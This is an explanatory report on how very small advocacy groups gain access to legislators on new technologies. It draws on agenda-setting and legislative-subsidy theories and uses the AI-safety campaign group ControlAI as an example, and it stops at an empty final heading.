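# How very small advocacy groups gain access to legislators when a new technology reaches the political agenda

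## What access to a legislator means and why it is scarce

Groups that want to change the law usually begin by seeking access to legislators. Access means being heard by a legislator or the legislator's staff, whether in a meeting, at a hearing or during the drafting of a bill. It is scarce because companies, trade unions, charities and campaigners ask for far more of it than legislators have time to give.

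Some very small groups do gain access to legislators. In December 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), had no contacts in the UK Parliament. Sixteen months later 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The statement cites scientists' warnings of human extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About three of the group's staff had done the UK political work. The count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* by lgonza, who belongs to a network that works with ControlAI.

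### The forms of access

A meeting with a junior staffer is the easiest form of access to get. Staffers are employed by a legislator or committee to screen requests, gather information and write drafts. In a US congressional office, the junior staffer may be a legislative correspondent, a generally entry-level employee who manages letters from constituents and also meets interest groups. The group gets half an hour and leaves a short summary, and the office has its name on file, but often nothing more happens.

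The same half hour can achieve more with a senior staffer. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) draws on 1,377 job advertisements to describe what members of Congress want from their staff. A House legislative director leads the legislative team, briefs the member on all policy matters and advances the member's proposals in committee. If an argument convinces the director, the member therefore has a fair chance of hearing it from someone they trust.

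Only members can vote, sign a letter or speak in the chamber, and they are much harder to reach than their staff. According to lgonza, in about nine months of work in Washington, ControlAI briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. Groups that publish a number of "briefings" do not always say whether they briefed members or staff. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who led ControlAI's early UK meetings, counts the lawmakers and separately lists eight meetings that only staff attended.

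Testifying at a hearing is even more valuable because the group speaks on the public record to several members at once, and other offices and reporters can read the transcript. Most panels have room for only a few witnesses.

The most valuable form of access is helping to draft a bill, because the group's wording can end up in the law. Ellis and Groll (2018), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, cite an 85-line bill from the House Financial Services Committee. Citigroup's lobbyists had supplied 70 of the lines, and the committee changed two words, for grammar. More often, a staffer asks an outside group to check a definition or comment on a draft.

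This order is only rough. Five minutes with a distracted member may help a group less than an hour with the committee lawyer who is writing the clause it cares about. Newcomers also tend to overestimate the access they will have at first. Andrew Goldberg, a former congressional staffer who advises small associations, warns in Bloomberg Government's *How Small Trade Groups Can Build Potent Government Relations* (2026) that their leaders may expect late-night calls from a committee chair who wants their view on a bill, when gaining any access at all takes time.

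### Access and influence

Influence is a change in what a legislator says or does that would not have happened without the group. A group can have plenty of access and very little influence. ControlAI drafted the entire Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons. That is about as much drafting access as anyone can get. But it was a private member's bill, one brought forward by an individual MP instead of the government. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

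A group can also influence legislators without having access to them. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate change law, and ran it mainly by post. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. An MP could take that public position because of the letters without meeting anyone from the group.

Signatures on a group's own statement fall somewhere between access and influence. By signing, a legislator says something publicly, and nobody could have signed ControlAI's statement if ControlAI had not written it, so a signature counts as influence in a weak sense. Whether it amounts to more depends on what the signer thought beforehand and does afterwards. A peer who had worried about AI for years may simply have used the statement to say so.

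In all these cases, it is hard to show that an outcome would not have happened without the meeting, because nobody can observe the same legislator both with and without it. Field experiments come closest, since they randomly vary one feature of a request or meeting and compare the results. Lobbying registers, hearing lists and staff surveys can show how often each sort of group gets access, but seldom why. Case histories and campaigners' own records can follow a group from its first email to a draft bill, but they are prone to selection on success, the bias that comes from studying groups that got access and overlooking those that failed.

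### Who decides

A request for a meeting usually goes through several staff before it reaches the member. In the job advertisements that the Congressional Research Service collected, schedulers organise and track the member's invitations. Many House offices combine this job with that of executive assistant, and their advertisements also list recommending which invitations to accept or decline. Meeting advocacy groups is a standard duty of legislative assistants, who also draft bills, write floor statements and answer constituents' mail. The advertisements describe what members wanted from these jobs, and any one office may work differently.

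A new technology may have no legislative assistant clearly responsible for it, unlike a long-established issue such as farm subsidies or veterans' health. A request about it can go to whoever covers commerce, defence or science, or to nobody in particular.

The person who first opens the email is also increasingly likely to be temporary. Awan, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, finds from House spending records that interns and other non-permanent staff made up about 19 percent of House offices' capacity by 2025, close to the 21 percent for legislative staff. Over the previous nine years, the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides, the traditional first jobs in Congress, fell from about 1,883 to 1,574. Most interns stay a few months, so a group that has explained itself to one may have to start again the next term.

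Committees run hearings and have their own staff. In the US Congress, the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority party's staff choose a smaller number. A select committee of the House of Commons normally publishes a call for written evidence, and its members, advised by their clerks, then choose whom to question in person. A group can be on good terms with a dozen members' offices and still not know the people who choose the witnesses.

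### Why time is short

The US figures come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023), which both use telephone directories. The Commons figures come from two written answers that the MP Charlotte Nichols gave on behalf of the committee overseeing the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices. *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority* (Nichols, 2026) gives the number of staff that the budget assumes, and *Members* (Nichols, 2026) lists about 3,900 posts by type.

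| Chamber | Staff per member | Staff nearest to policy work | Issues per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 2023 | 15 | 8 in the Washington office | 1 to 9 for a legislative assistant |
| US Senate, 2022 | about 42 | about 25 in the Washington office | 1 to 9 for a legislative assistant |
| UK Commons, 2024–26 | 5 in the notional budget; many offices have more | fewer than 2 in research posts | every subject, between one or two people |

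The third column makes American offices look better staffed for legislative work than they are. The eight people in a House member's Washington office include a scheduler, a press secretary and a chief of staff, and Awan's percentages suggest that only three or four people in an average office do legislative work. The office also cannot grow with its workload, because the law has capped a House member at 18 permanent staff since the 1970s. Members have moved some of those staff from Washington to their districts. Petersen's figures show that the average Washington staff fell from 9.5 in 1977 to 8.4 in 2023, while the average district staff rose from 5.4 to 6.7.

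District staff spend much of their time on casework, which means helping constituents with problems involving public agencies. Roll Call (2026) reports an informal 2024 survey in which House offices opened on average 10 to 51 new cases a week, and Senate offices 40 to 325. In the Commons, more than half of the posts that Nichols lists are in the two executive grades, which include the caseworkers. García Martínez found that MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituency matters, and that some members of the House of Lords had no staff. IPSA's chief executive told MPs that casework had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election, and its chair admitted that IPSA lacked good data on how much casework there was (Speaker's Committee for IPSA, transcript of *IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026).

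Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Brain Drain*, surveyed congressional staff in 2017 and 2019 and found that the average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day. Two thirds of all staff worked fifty hours a week or more, and the average tenure was 3.1 years. A staffer with six issues and a fifty-hour week has about eight hours for each, including time spent on mail, hearings and votes. Few people answer such surveys, though. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's 2017 *Congressional Capacity Survey* drew 441 replies from 8,485 people.

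### The advice legislatures have of their own

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to answer its questions about new technology. The office wrote some 750 studies under a board with equal numbers from each party, and closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority ended its funding. That year the same majority cut House committee staff from 1,947 to 1,258. Saksa, writing for Roll Call, says committee staff are generally considered Congress's subject experts, and notes that their number in the House fell by more than a third between 1978 and 2023. Petersen's annual counts show that most of that fall happened in 1995. Senate committees also lost staff in 1995, but by 2022 they had more than in 1977.

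No single body took over the closed office's work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began writing technology assessments in the early 2000s and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service has specialists who answer questions from individual offices. In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which dates from 1989, writes short briefings for both Houses. All three are nonpartisan, and for that reason the Research Service and the UK office do not tell members which policy to support. A legislator who wants a recommendation about an unfamiliar technology within a week will generally have to ask someone outside the legislature.

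### What counts as a very small group

In this report, a very small group is an advocacy organisation with fewer than about 20 paid staff, whatever its funding or number of supporters. ControlAI qualifies, with 9 to 15 full-time employees across all its work in 2025 and early 2026. Friends of the Earth, with 120 to 150, is far above the limit. The cut-off is chosen for convenience. It narrowly excludes the anti-poverty charity Results UK, which has 23 staff, though only six to eight of them work on Parliament.

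A group with few staff can still have money or backing. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, had four to six staff and a wealthy Labour donor as its chair.

Member companies fund a small trade association, so a staff of two or three may speak for an entire industry. Goldberg advises such associations to offer legislators what their members know and others do not, such as a specific change to Medicare that nobody else has raised.

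Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law in the UK, has no industry behind it and a team of about 15, most of them volunteers. It relies on its 75,523 registered supporters to press their own MPs. An MP who agrees to see Zero Hour may be responding to the people at the meeting or to the voters who wrote in beforehand, and we can't tell which from the size of the group's staff.

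## How policy windows open: agenda-setting theory and its tests

Legislators and their staff have so little time that they have to ignore most of the issues people bring them. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get officials' serious attention, and two American accounts of it have shaped most of the research. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and tried to explain why an issue gets attention at one moment and not another. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change all at once.

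Agenda-setting theory is about what governments pay attention to, and it covers only in passing who gets a meeting. It still matters for very small groups, because an office is much more likely to agree to a meeting when it is already thinking about the subject.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon borrowed from the 1972 "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In their model, problems, solutions and people with time to spare turn up separately, and often get attached to each other because they happen to be present at the same time. People do not start with a problem, list the options and pick the best. Kingdon thought that the federal government worked in much the same way, with three mostly independent streams of activity.

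In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions as problems that government should deal with. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, list three ways this happens. An indicator, such as an index of housing affordability, may get worse. A focusing event, such as a flood or a financial crisis, may draw attention. Officials may also get feedback that an existing programme is failing. Usually somebody still has to persuade them that the condition is a problem and that it deserves time they could spend on something else.

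In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics, consultants and interest groups work on proposals. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a primeval soup, where most disappear and a few combine into something that lasts. A proposal tends to survive if it looks technically workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and has some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. This process is slow because specialists and officials need time to get used to a new idea.

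The political stream consists of the government and legislature, organised interests and the national mood, which is what officials believe a large part of the country thinks. Officials can misjudge this mood. Herweg and colleagues cite a study of Germany's labour market reforms that drew largely on memoirs and found that leading politicians had misread it.

### What opens a window, and what closes it

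A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available proposal and political conditions make action on an issue possible. In Kingdon's account, a window opens because of a change in the problem stream or the political stream, such as a shock, a new government or a shift in the national mood. Some windows open on schedule, as when a legislature has to renew an expiring law. In the US Congress, a bill that members feel they must pass, such as the annual defence bill, gives people a regular chance to attach other measures.

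A new proposal does not open a policy window, however good it is. Kingdon thought interest groups rarely open one either, because they mostly try to block or change what is already on the agenda. A small group therefore usually has to wait for an event it cannot control.

Even a shock may not be enough. *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a Brookings Institution report (Signé, 2026), describes Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that the effect of a focusing event varies by policy area, depending on whether the public was already interested, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Sometimes people credit a shock with attention that began earlier. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) gives the example of the EU's data protection law. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance brought the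 law public attention, but one study cited in the paper found that the subject had reached the agenda because of concern that member states' rules differed.

Herweg and colleagues argue that politicians are much more likely to pay attention to a problem if it threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's first government in Germany, for example, had promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number but took up the issue only about half a year before the next election.

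Successful policy entrepreneurs have a proposal ready before an issue gets attention. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, points out that officials' attention jumps quickly from one issue to another, while a workable proposal for major change can take years or decades to develop. Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs as people or groups that invest time and resources in attaching their proposal to a problem when a window opens. While they waited, they gave talks, wrote position papers and letters, drafted bills, testified at hearings and had lunch with influential people. When the window opened, they argued that their proposal answered the current problem and looked for a politician who would gather votes for it.

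Testifying and drafting are forms of access, so entrepreneurs need some access before the window opens. Kingdon thought they also need a claim to a hearing, which he said could come from expertise, the ability to speak for others, or an official position with the power to decide. A very small campaign group has no official position, but it can speak for others if it has member companies or thousands of supporters. Otherwise it has to rely on expertise, which counts for more when few others have it.

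Policy windows close for ordinary reasons, several of which are listed in a summary of Kingdon's book by Commons Library, an online collection of material for campaigners. Officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, or decide they are getting nowhere. The crisis may pass, a key person may leave, or people may fail to agree on a single proposal.

Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney, drawing on many later studies, argues that entrepreneurs in small countries and in regional or local government can sometimes help make the wave. If so, a small group may have a better chance of helping to open a policy window in a city or a US state than in a national legislature.

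### Starting from a problem or from a proposal

Entrepreneurs can start with a problem or with a proposal. Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe these two approaches using terms from Nikolaos Zahariadis, a political scientist who extended Kingdon's work beyond the United States. In consequential coupling, officials already see a situation as a problem, and an entrepreneur offers a proposal for dealing with it. For example, after a serious flood, a minister asks how to prevent the next one. In doctrinal coupling, the entrepreneur has a favourite proposal, waits for a political moment such as a change of government, and looks for a problem that the proposal could solve. For example, a party that has just won office with a promise to privatise looks for companies to sell and reasons for selling them.

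What a group should bring to a meeting depends on which of these is happening. An official who is worried about a problem will ask whether the proposal would fix it. An official with a programme will ask whether the proposal belongs in it, and the answer can depend on framing, which means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. Herweg and colleagues imagine a social democratic government that would normally refuse to cut unemployment benefits. A policy entrepreneur might persuade it to cut them by presenting the cut as a way to reduce unemployment.

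Cairney thinks that people in politics usually start with a proposal and then look for a problem it could solve, although newcomers expect the opposite. A group may therefore keep the same proposal for years and change the problem it offers to solve. This is somewhat risky because a staffer who has heard the proposal presented as an answer to three different problems may stop believing it solves any of them.

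### Long stability and sudden change

Most areas of policy stay much the same for long periods, though Kingdon's account makes it sound as if almost any issue could rise on the agenda at almost any time. Baumgartner and Jones explained this stability with the idea of a policy monopoly, in which a settled group of insiders controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Outsiders who see the issue differently have no institution to take their case to.

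Their best-known example is nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s most officials treated it as a source of cheap, modern energy, and one commission and one congressional committee handled nearly all of it. Opponents later persuaded people to see it as a question of safety. Other committees, state regulators and the courts became involved, which gave critics more places to make their case and officials more willing to listen. By the late 1970s the commission and the committee had lost their monopoly over nuclear policy.

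Redefining an issue can take more than evidence. Cairney describes how tobacco campaigners combined research on smoking with appeals about harm to children, calculated what smoking cost the economy, and set the right to clean air against the right to smoke. A group that fails to persuade one committee can also take the same argument to a more sympathetic one, a state legislature or a court, a practice Baumgartner and Jones called venue shopping.

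Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later looked for the same pattern in government budgets. They found that most spending lines change a little each year and a few change enormously, with fewer moderate changes than a normal distribution would produce. This is good evidence that long periods of stability in policy are broken by sudden jumps, but weaker evidence about the cause, because a budget line can jump without any new definition of the issue or any new institution taking charge. The pattern also doesn't show when the next jump will come.

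### Why a new technology is different

A new technology usually has no policy monopoly, because people have not agreed on what sort of issue it is. A drone can be an aviation hazard, a threat to privacy, a weapon or a delivery vehicle, and each definition brings in different witnesses. Several committees may have some claim to the subject while none has staff who know it well. Often there is also no established lobby. A legislator's office knows which organisations to ring about veterans' health, but it may know nobody who works on a technology that hardly existed two years ago. The office then has a reason to meet a group of five people if one of them understands the technology.

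Hemesath and Wenzelburger develop this argument in more detail by distinguishing two kinds of ambiguity. In interpretative ambiguity, which Kingdon mostly had in mind, there is plenty of information but people disagree about what it means. In epistemic ambiguity, there is so little information that nobody is sure what to measure. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect trusted experts to become more visible under epistemic ambiguity and to have a better chance of defining the problem, even though the experts have less evidence to offer. Officials cannot judge whether a proposal is technically workable, so they rely more on whether it seems acceptable. They may fall back on a general rule, such as restricting something until there is evidence that it is safe, or borrow a measure from another field. Examples include the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms and the regulation of nanotechnology.

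As knowledge accumulates, more people can build their own account of the problem, and the issue becomes part of older disputes between parties and economic interests. Hemesath and Wenzelburger think far-reaching proposals then become harder to pass and small adjustments become easier. Their article is theoretical and uses cases to illustrate the argument, not to test it.

They also argue that politicians are reluctant to spend time on a poorly defined issue that could go badly for them, and that interest groups are reluctant to campaign on one. Early on, a small group may therefore have few rivals for meetings but also find few offices that want to hold them. The best time to seek access may be a little later, after an event or public alarm has made the subject urgent but before anyone else has become the obvious source of advice.

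The companies developing a new technology may already have lobbyists. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in all three streams. These companies can draw attention to particular problems, present their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. If they develop the technology, officials already know whom to contact. The argument about missing lobbies fits technologies developed by start-ups and hobbyists much better.

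### How well the theories have done in tests

Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, count 645 articles in English between 2000 and 2022 that applied Kingdon's ideas, now usually called the multiple streams framework. They also give the framework's core hypothesis, as formulated by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, that agenda change "becomes more likely" if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

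Few of the early studies tested anything so definite. In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 applications of the multiple streams framework from 2000 to 2013. They found that researchers often used the same terms to mean different things, which made their studies hard to compare. Researchers who study the European Union, for instance, have each defined its political stream differently.

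DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, continued the count for 2014 to 2022. They found 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon's book or later handbook chapters on the framework, but only 334 that applied it. Annual applications rose from 19 to 59. Health made up 27 percent of applications, governance 25 percent and the environment 13 percent. Technology was one of several small categories that together made up 19 percent, so the framework has been tested much less on new technologies than its popularity suggests.

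*Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (DeLeo and Chow, 2024) is one of the few studies that covers all three streams. It examines how Massachusetts came to deal with adaptation to climate change. DeLeo and Chow measured attention over time using the detailed coverage of a wire service that reports on the state government from start to finish. They used a regression to estimate what moved that attention, then traced the sequence of events to see how windows opened and what entrepreneurs did. The framework fitted the case well with few changes. The main cause of agenda change was the political stream, above all the election of a Republican governor. This is discouraging for small advocacy groups, because none could have brought about the most important event. The study covers only one state and one issue.

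Public attention seems to influence Congress in some cases. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, who compared discussion of AI on social media with attention to it in Congress. Public attention tended to precede congressional attention, but only when people discussed the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethics did not have the same effect, even though policymakers were becoming more interested in ethics. A group that relies on supporters to press their representatives cannot assume that every kind of public concern will gain attention in Congress.

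Khan and colleagues (2025) propose adding a fourth stream to the framework for the media, public opinion and social movements, which they say constantly affects the other three. Additions like this may make the framework more realistic, but they also give researchers another factor that can explain any outcome.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that researchers identify policy windows in hindsight. A researcher who starts with a law that passed can nearly always find an event shortly before it and call that the window. Paul Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the framework, warned in 2016 that the window could become a "deus ex machina" in explanations after the fact. Working backwards from laws that passed is a form of selection on success, like judging campaigns only by the groups that got meetings.

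Defenders reply that researchers should also study windows that opened and led to nothing. Herweg and colleagues give two examples, but admit that there are few such studies. Zahariadis examined four political windows and two problem windows for the privatisation of British Rail between 1974 and 1992, and compared the failed attempts with the eventual success. The entrepreneurs' position and strategy made a large difference. Another team studied the Nixon administration's idea of funding education with a national sales tax, which never reached the agenda because political conditions were against it.

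In 2007 the political scientist Paul Sabatier objected that the framework was hard to falsify because it lacked explicit hypotheses and had fluid concepts. The core hypothesis is partly a response to this objection. Herweg and colleagues have also written rules for measuring each part of the hypothesis. By these rules, the political stream is ready when a key politician, such as the responsible minister, actively supports the proposal and is willing to gather a majority for it.

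The rules are an improvement, but this one creates a problem. If a minister already backs a proposal, the proposal is very close to being on the agenda, so the condition nearly repeats the result it should explain. The words "more likely" also mean that no single case can refute the hypothesis. Testing it would require many cases, with and without windows, but Zohlnhöfer and Herweg acknowledge that the vast majority of studies are still case studies. They say that researchers now have the tools to do better and no excuse for telling loose stories.

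Another objection is that Kingdon took American institutions for granted. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, argue that formal rules affect who can take part in policymaking. Small groups can compete with the executive over how to define a problem where power is divided and many bodies can block a decision, but the executive has the advantage where power is concentrated. Formal rules also affect where policy researchers work. In France they tend to be in or around government-sponsored bodies, while in the United States they are spread across many independent organisations. Unwritten rules matter too. In Latin America, long-standing practices gave business associations a strong position in anti-corruption policy and kept other groups' proposals off the agenda.

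How long a policy window must stay open for a bill to pass depends partly on the formal rules. A single-party majority government in a parliamentary system may need only a short window, because few others can block its bills. The US system has more points at which someone can block a bill, so bills there need a longer window.

Defenders have largely accepted this objection and adapted the framework. In parliamentary systems, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg write, political parties matter more than interest groups or the national mood, and party specialists can be important in developing proposals. A small group in London would therefore benefit from finding the people who write a party's policy. This argument is more about influence than access. A backbench MP may be easier to meet than a member of Congress but have much less say in what the government does.

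### What later evidence can check

Together, these accounts imply some predictions about very small groups' access to legislators. Neither Kingdon nor Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain access, so a failed prediction would count more against this use of their theories than against the theories themselves.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Access is easiest early, once an issue is urgent but before people agree on what sort of issue it is | Small groups get no larger a share of meetings and hearing seats in the first years than later |
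| Groups with a ready proposal do better than groups that only raise a concern | Offices see both kinds of group equally often |
| Small groups' access narrows as companies and larger organisations arrive | Small groups keep their share after rivals have set up lobbying teams |
| Small groups find it easier to be heard when an issue is rising than when politicians are settling the text | Groups that had early meetings are just as likely to have a part in the final drafting |

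The last prediction comes from work on what happens after an issue reaches the agenda. Signé describes a model by Michael Howlett and colleagues in which many people take part in agenda-setting but only those with formal authority take part in the decision. He also cites Øvald (2024), who argues that the first window produces only a commitment to do something. Politicians then bargain over what to do, and they may not invite the people who raised the issue.

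A small group's share of the meetings about a technology is a better measure of its access than the number of meetings it gets. When a technology becomes important, offices hold more meetings about it, so a small group could have more meetings every year while its share shrinks.

A group could also get early access for reasons unrelated to policy windows. Legislators may simply meet with people who already agree with them and can do useful work, as the theory of lobbying as help to allies suggests. The effects of timing and agreement would be easiest to separate if the same office refused to meet with a group before an event and agreed afterwards, with the same member and the same request.

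The theories differ on whether early definitions of a technology have lasting influence. If Baumgartner and Jones are right that settled definitions can last for decades, a group that helps to define a new technology could affect policy long after larger organisations have replaced it in meetings. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect early definitions to be fragile, because they rest on little evidence and later research will reveal what they left out. Biotechnology is a good test case, since the definitions people gave it in the 1970s have had fifty years to last or fail.

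## Why a busy office says yes: lobbying as help to allies

Legislators' offices do not have time to see everyone who asks, so a group that gets a meeting has usually offered something the office wants. Political scientists have three main theories of what that is. In exchange theories, lobbyists offer money or votes and expect favours in return. In persuasion theories, they offer information that may change a legislator's mind. In the theory of legislative subsidy, they give information and labour to legislators who already share their aim, so that those legislators can do more on the issue.

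Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed the subsidy theory in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* partly to explain why groups with little to trade get access to legislators. Congressional offices regularly ask public-interest groups to testify, give them plenty of access and sometimes approach them first. Yet few of these groups have a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations and passes them to candidates, and many have no large membership to mobilise at an election. Hall and Deardorff's examples include the Cato Institute, a think tank much bigger than the groups this report covers. A group of five people has even less to trade, so its meetings are even harder to explain as a bargain.

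### Money and votes

In exchange theories, a political action committee (PAC) gives a legislator money and the legislator votes its way, usually under an implicit agreement. No court would enforce such a deal, so either side could accept the benefit and not do its part. Some theorists think trust built up over years keeps both sides to these deals. The economist Thomas Stratmann argued that groups pay partly before a vote and partly after it.

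The sums are also surprisingly small. Stratmann studied farm groups' donations to members of Congress around votes on two farm bills. Hall and Deardorff read his results as showing that an extra $180 or so bought a vote in 1985, and an extra $130 in 1990. PACs also give most to legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they least need to buy. Field experiments suggest that donations can help people get meetings, but donations cannot explain why offices meet groups that never donate.

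Groups can also trade things other than money. Albareda, Van Acoleyen and Coen apply exchange theory to meetings in the European Union's executive branch. They expect officials and interest groups to meet if each can offer the information and legitimacy the other wants. An official who has met only companies may want to be able to say that campaigners were heard too. A very small group can serve that purpose, but the official may then have no further use for it.

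### Information the legislator lacks

In *Gaining Access*, Hansen (1991) studied the American farm lobby from 1919 to 1981. Lawmakers were often unsure which positions would help them win re-election. Farm groups told them what voters at home wanted and praised them to those voters, and in return lawmakers seriously considered the groups' views. Lawmakers had many such informants and had to choose which to consult most closely.

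The Farm Bureau was a large general farmers' organisation, but it lost its leading position to groups that each represented one commodity, such as dairy farmers. According to a review of Hansen's book by FEE, a free-market foundation, Hansen attributed this partly to specialisation, but the commodity groups had also tended to support existing farm programmes while the Farm Bureau worked against them. The commodity groups could also speak for voters in legislators' districts. A small group concerned about a new technology is specialised too, but it usually can't tell legislators anything about their districts that they don't already know.

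David Austen-Smith and John Wright (1994) built a formal model of persuasion in which lobbyists hold information that legislators lack and may have a reason to mislead them. Their model implies that both sides will lobby undecided legislators most, and will lobby friendly ones mainly to counteract the other side. Hall and Deardorff reply that, in practice, lobbyists spend most of their time with close allies. They also doubt that a legislator who only has to vote yes or no learns much from a lobbyist, since the legislator can also get advice from colleagues, party whips, committee reports and the White House.

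That second objection is weaker for a new technology, because there may be no committee report and colleagues may know nothing about it. Rasmusen (1993), using another formal model, concluded that lobbying can be socially useful, especially on obscure issues, and when a politician is wrongly confident of knowing what voters think. Hall and Deardorff themselves expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. When a technology is new to politics, weak preferences are common but public votes on it are rare.

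### Help with work the office already wants to do

Hall and Deardorff make five main assumptions about legislators:

- Influencing policy takes work, such as drafting amendments and building coalitions.
- Legislators and their staff have limited time and knowledge.
- Each legislator cares about several issues at once.
- Each cares about some of those issues more than others.
- Lobbyists are specialists, with more time and expertise on their issue than any legislator has.

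Given these assumptions, a lobbyist can get more done on an issue without changing what anyone wants. The lobbyist might write an analysis that a staffer has no time to write, or tell a bill's sponsor which colleagues are wavering and what worries them. One senator told the political scientist Donald Matthews that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would otherwise take hours to learn.

If lobbying is help to allies, access looks less like a favour. An office that wants to make progress on an issue gains from talking to a specialist on its side, so it has a reason to call first. David Whiteman, who studied communication in Congress, found that offices often do ask like-minded lobbyists for help. Allies have no bargain to break, and a lobbyist has little reason to mislead someone who wants the same result. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that trust may weaken when a group and a legislator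 share a goal but disagree about how to reach it.

### An illustrative example

A hypothetical office has 40 staff hours and spends ten of them on one issue. Two hours of work yield one unit of progress, so the office makes five units. If an advocacy group matches every hour the office spends on the issue, together they make ten units. The member wants the same things as before, but the office gets twice as much done on the issue. In an office where the member gives the issue no weight, the staff spend no time on it, so the group has no hours to match and its offer produces no progress.

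The group could instead do ten hours of work and hand it over with no conditions. The office would then move some of its own staff to other business. If it kept dividing its time in the same proportions, it would spend a quarter of the new total of 50 hours on the issue, or 12.5 hours, which would yield 6.25 units. The group's ten hours would add only 2.5 hours of work on its issue.

| Share of the office's 40 hours spent on the issue | Units of progress alone | With ten hours of work handed over | With every hour matched |
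|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 5 | 6.25 | 10 |
| A half | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

Lobbyists sometimes hand over finished work. Ellis and Groll cite the talking points that lobbyists for the drug company Genentech gave to 42 House members, split equally between the parties, who put them in the Congressional Record with few or no changes. This takes a member almost no effort. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists' help normally requires members to add effort of their own, because only a legislator can introduce an amendment or call in favours from colleagues. Typically, a member likes a lobbyist's idea and tells a staffer to drop other work and develop it.

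The example assumes that the office keeps spending ten hours of its own. In Hall and Deardorff's algebra, this holds only if the elasticity of substitution is one. The elasticity measures how readily a legislator gives up progress on one issue to get more on another. A legislator with a higher elasticity might move two more hours to the issue while the help lasts, and the office and the group would make 12 units together. One with a lower elasticity might take two hours away, leaving eight units. Either result is better for the group than five units.

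### What this means for a very small group

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on allies, seldom approach uncommitted legislators and leave opponents alone, because help is wasted on an office that gives an issue no weight. They also expect the strongest allies to get the most help. In the example, however, each hour that the group matches yields half a unit in both the quarter-time office and the half-time one. The half-time office just uses more of the group's hours. A group with two lobbyists may therefore do as well with a moderately interested member as with a devoted one, if it has few enough hours for either office to use them all.

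Allies can be hard to identify when a technology is new, because few legislators have taken a position on it. The group has to find legislators who already care about something the technology affects, such as children's safety or national security, and show them the connection. It also has to make its position clear. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily learn what a group wants from its past testimony, reports and press releases, but a new group may have hardly any.

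Constituents can change how much weight an office gives an issue. Hall and Deardorff imagine a campaign that makes parents more worried about air pollution and asthma. A legislator who already supports cleaner air works harder on it, an opponent becomes quieter, and one near the middle may change sides. A very small group without supporters can't do this by itself, so it has to work with whatever interest legislators already have.

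Expertise should be most useful to the offices that have the least of their own, because it saves them the most time. A staffer newly assigned to an unfamiliar technology may need days to learn what a draft clause refers to. Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to favour committee leaders, who have more professional staff and can make more progress with the same help. The best target would therefore be an office with power over the agenda and little knowledge of the subject, and a new technology may create many such offices.

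The subsidy theory also gives a reason to expect small groups to lose ground as larger organisations arrive. Staff time limits how much help an office can use, so groups compete for the same hours. Money starts to matter at this point, because a company with twenty lobbyists can analyse every amendment and answer every call. The office may also hire someone who knows the subject, and then need less outside help. Hall and Deardorff explain how groups without money can get access, but warn that these groups may still do little to offset the influence of richer ones.

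### Evidence from a fight over clean air

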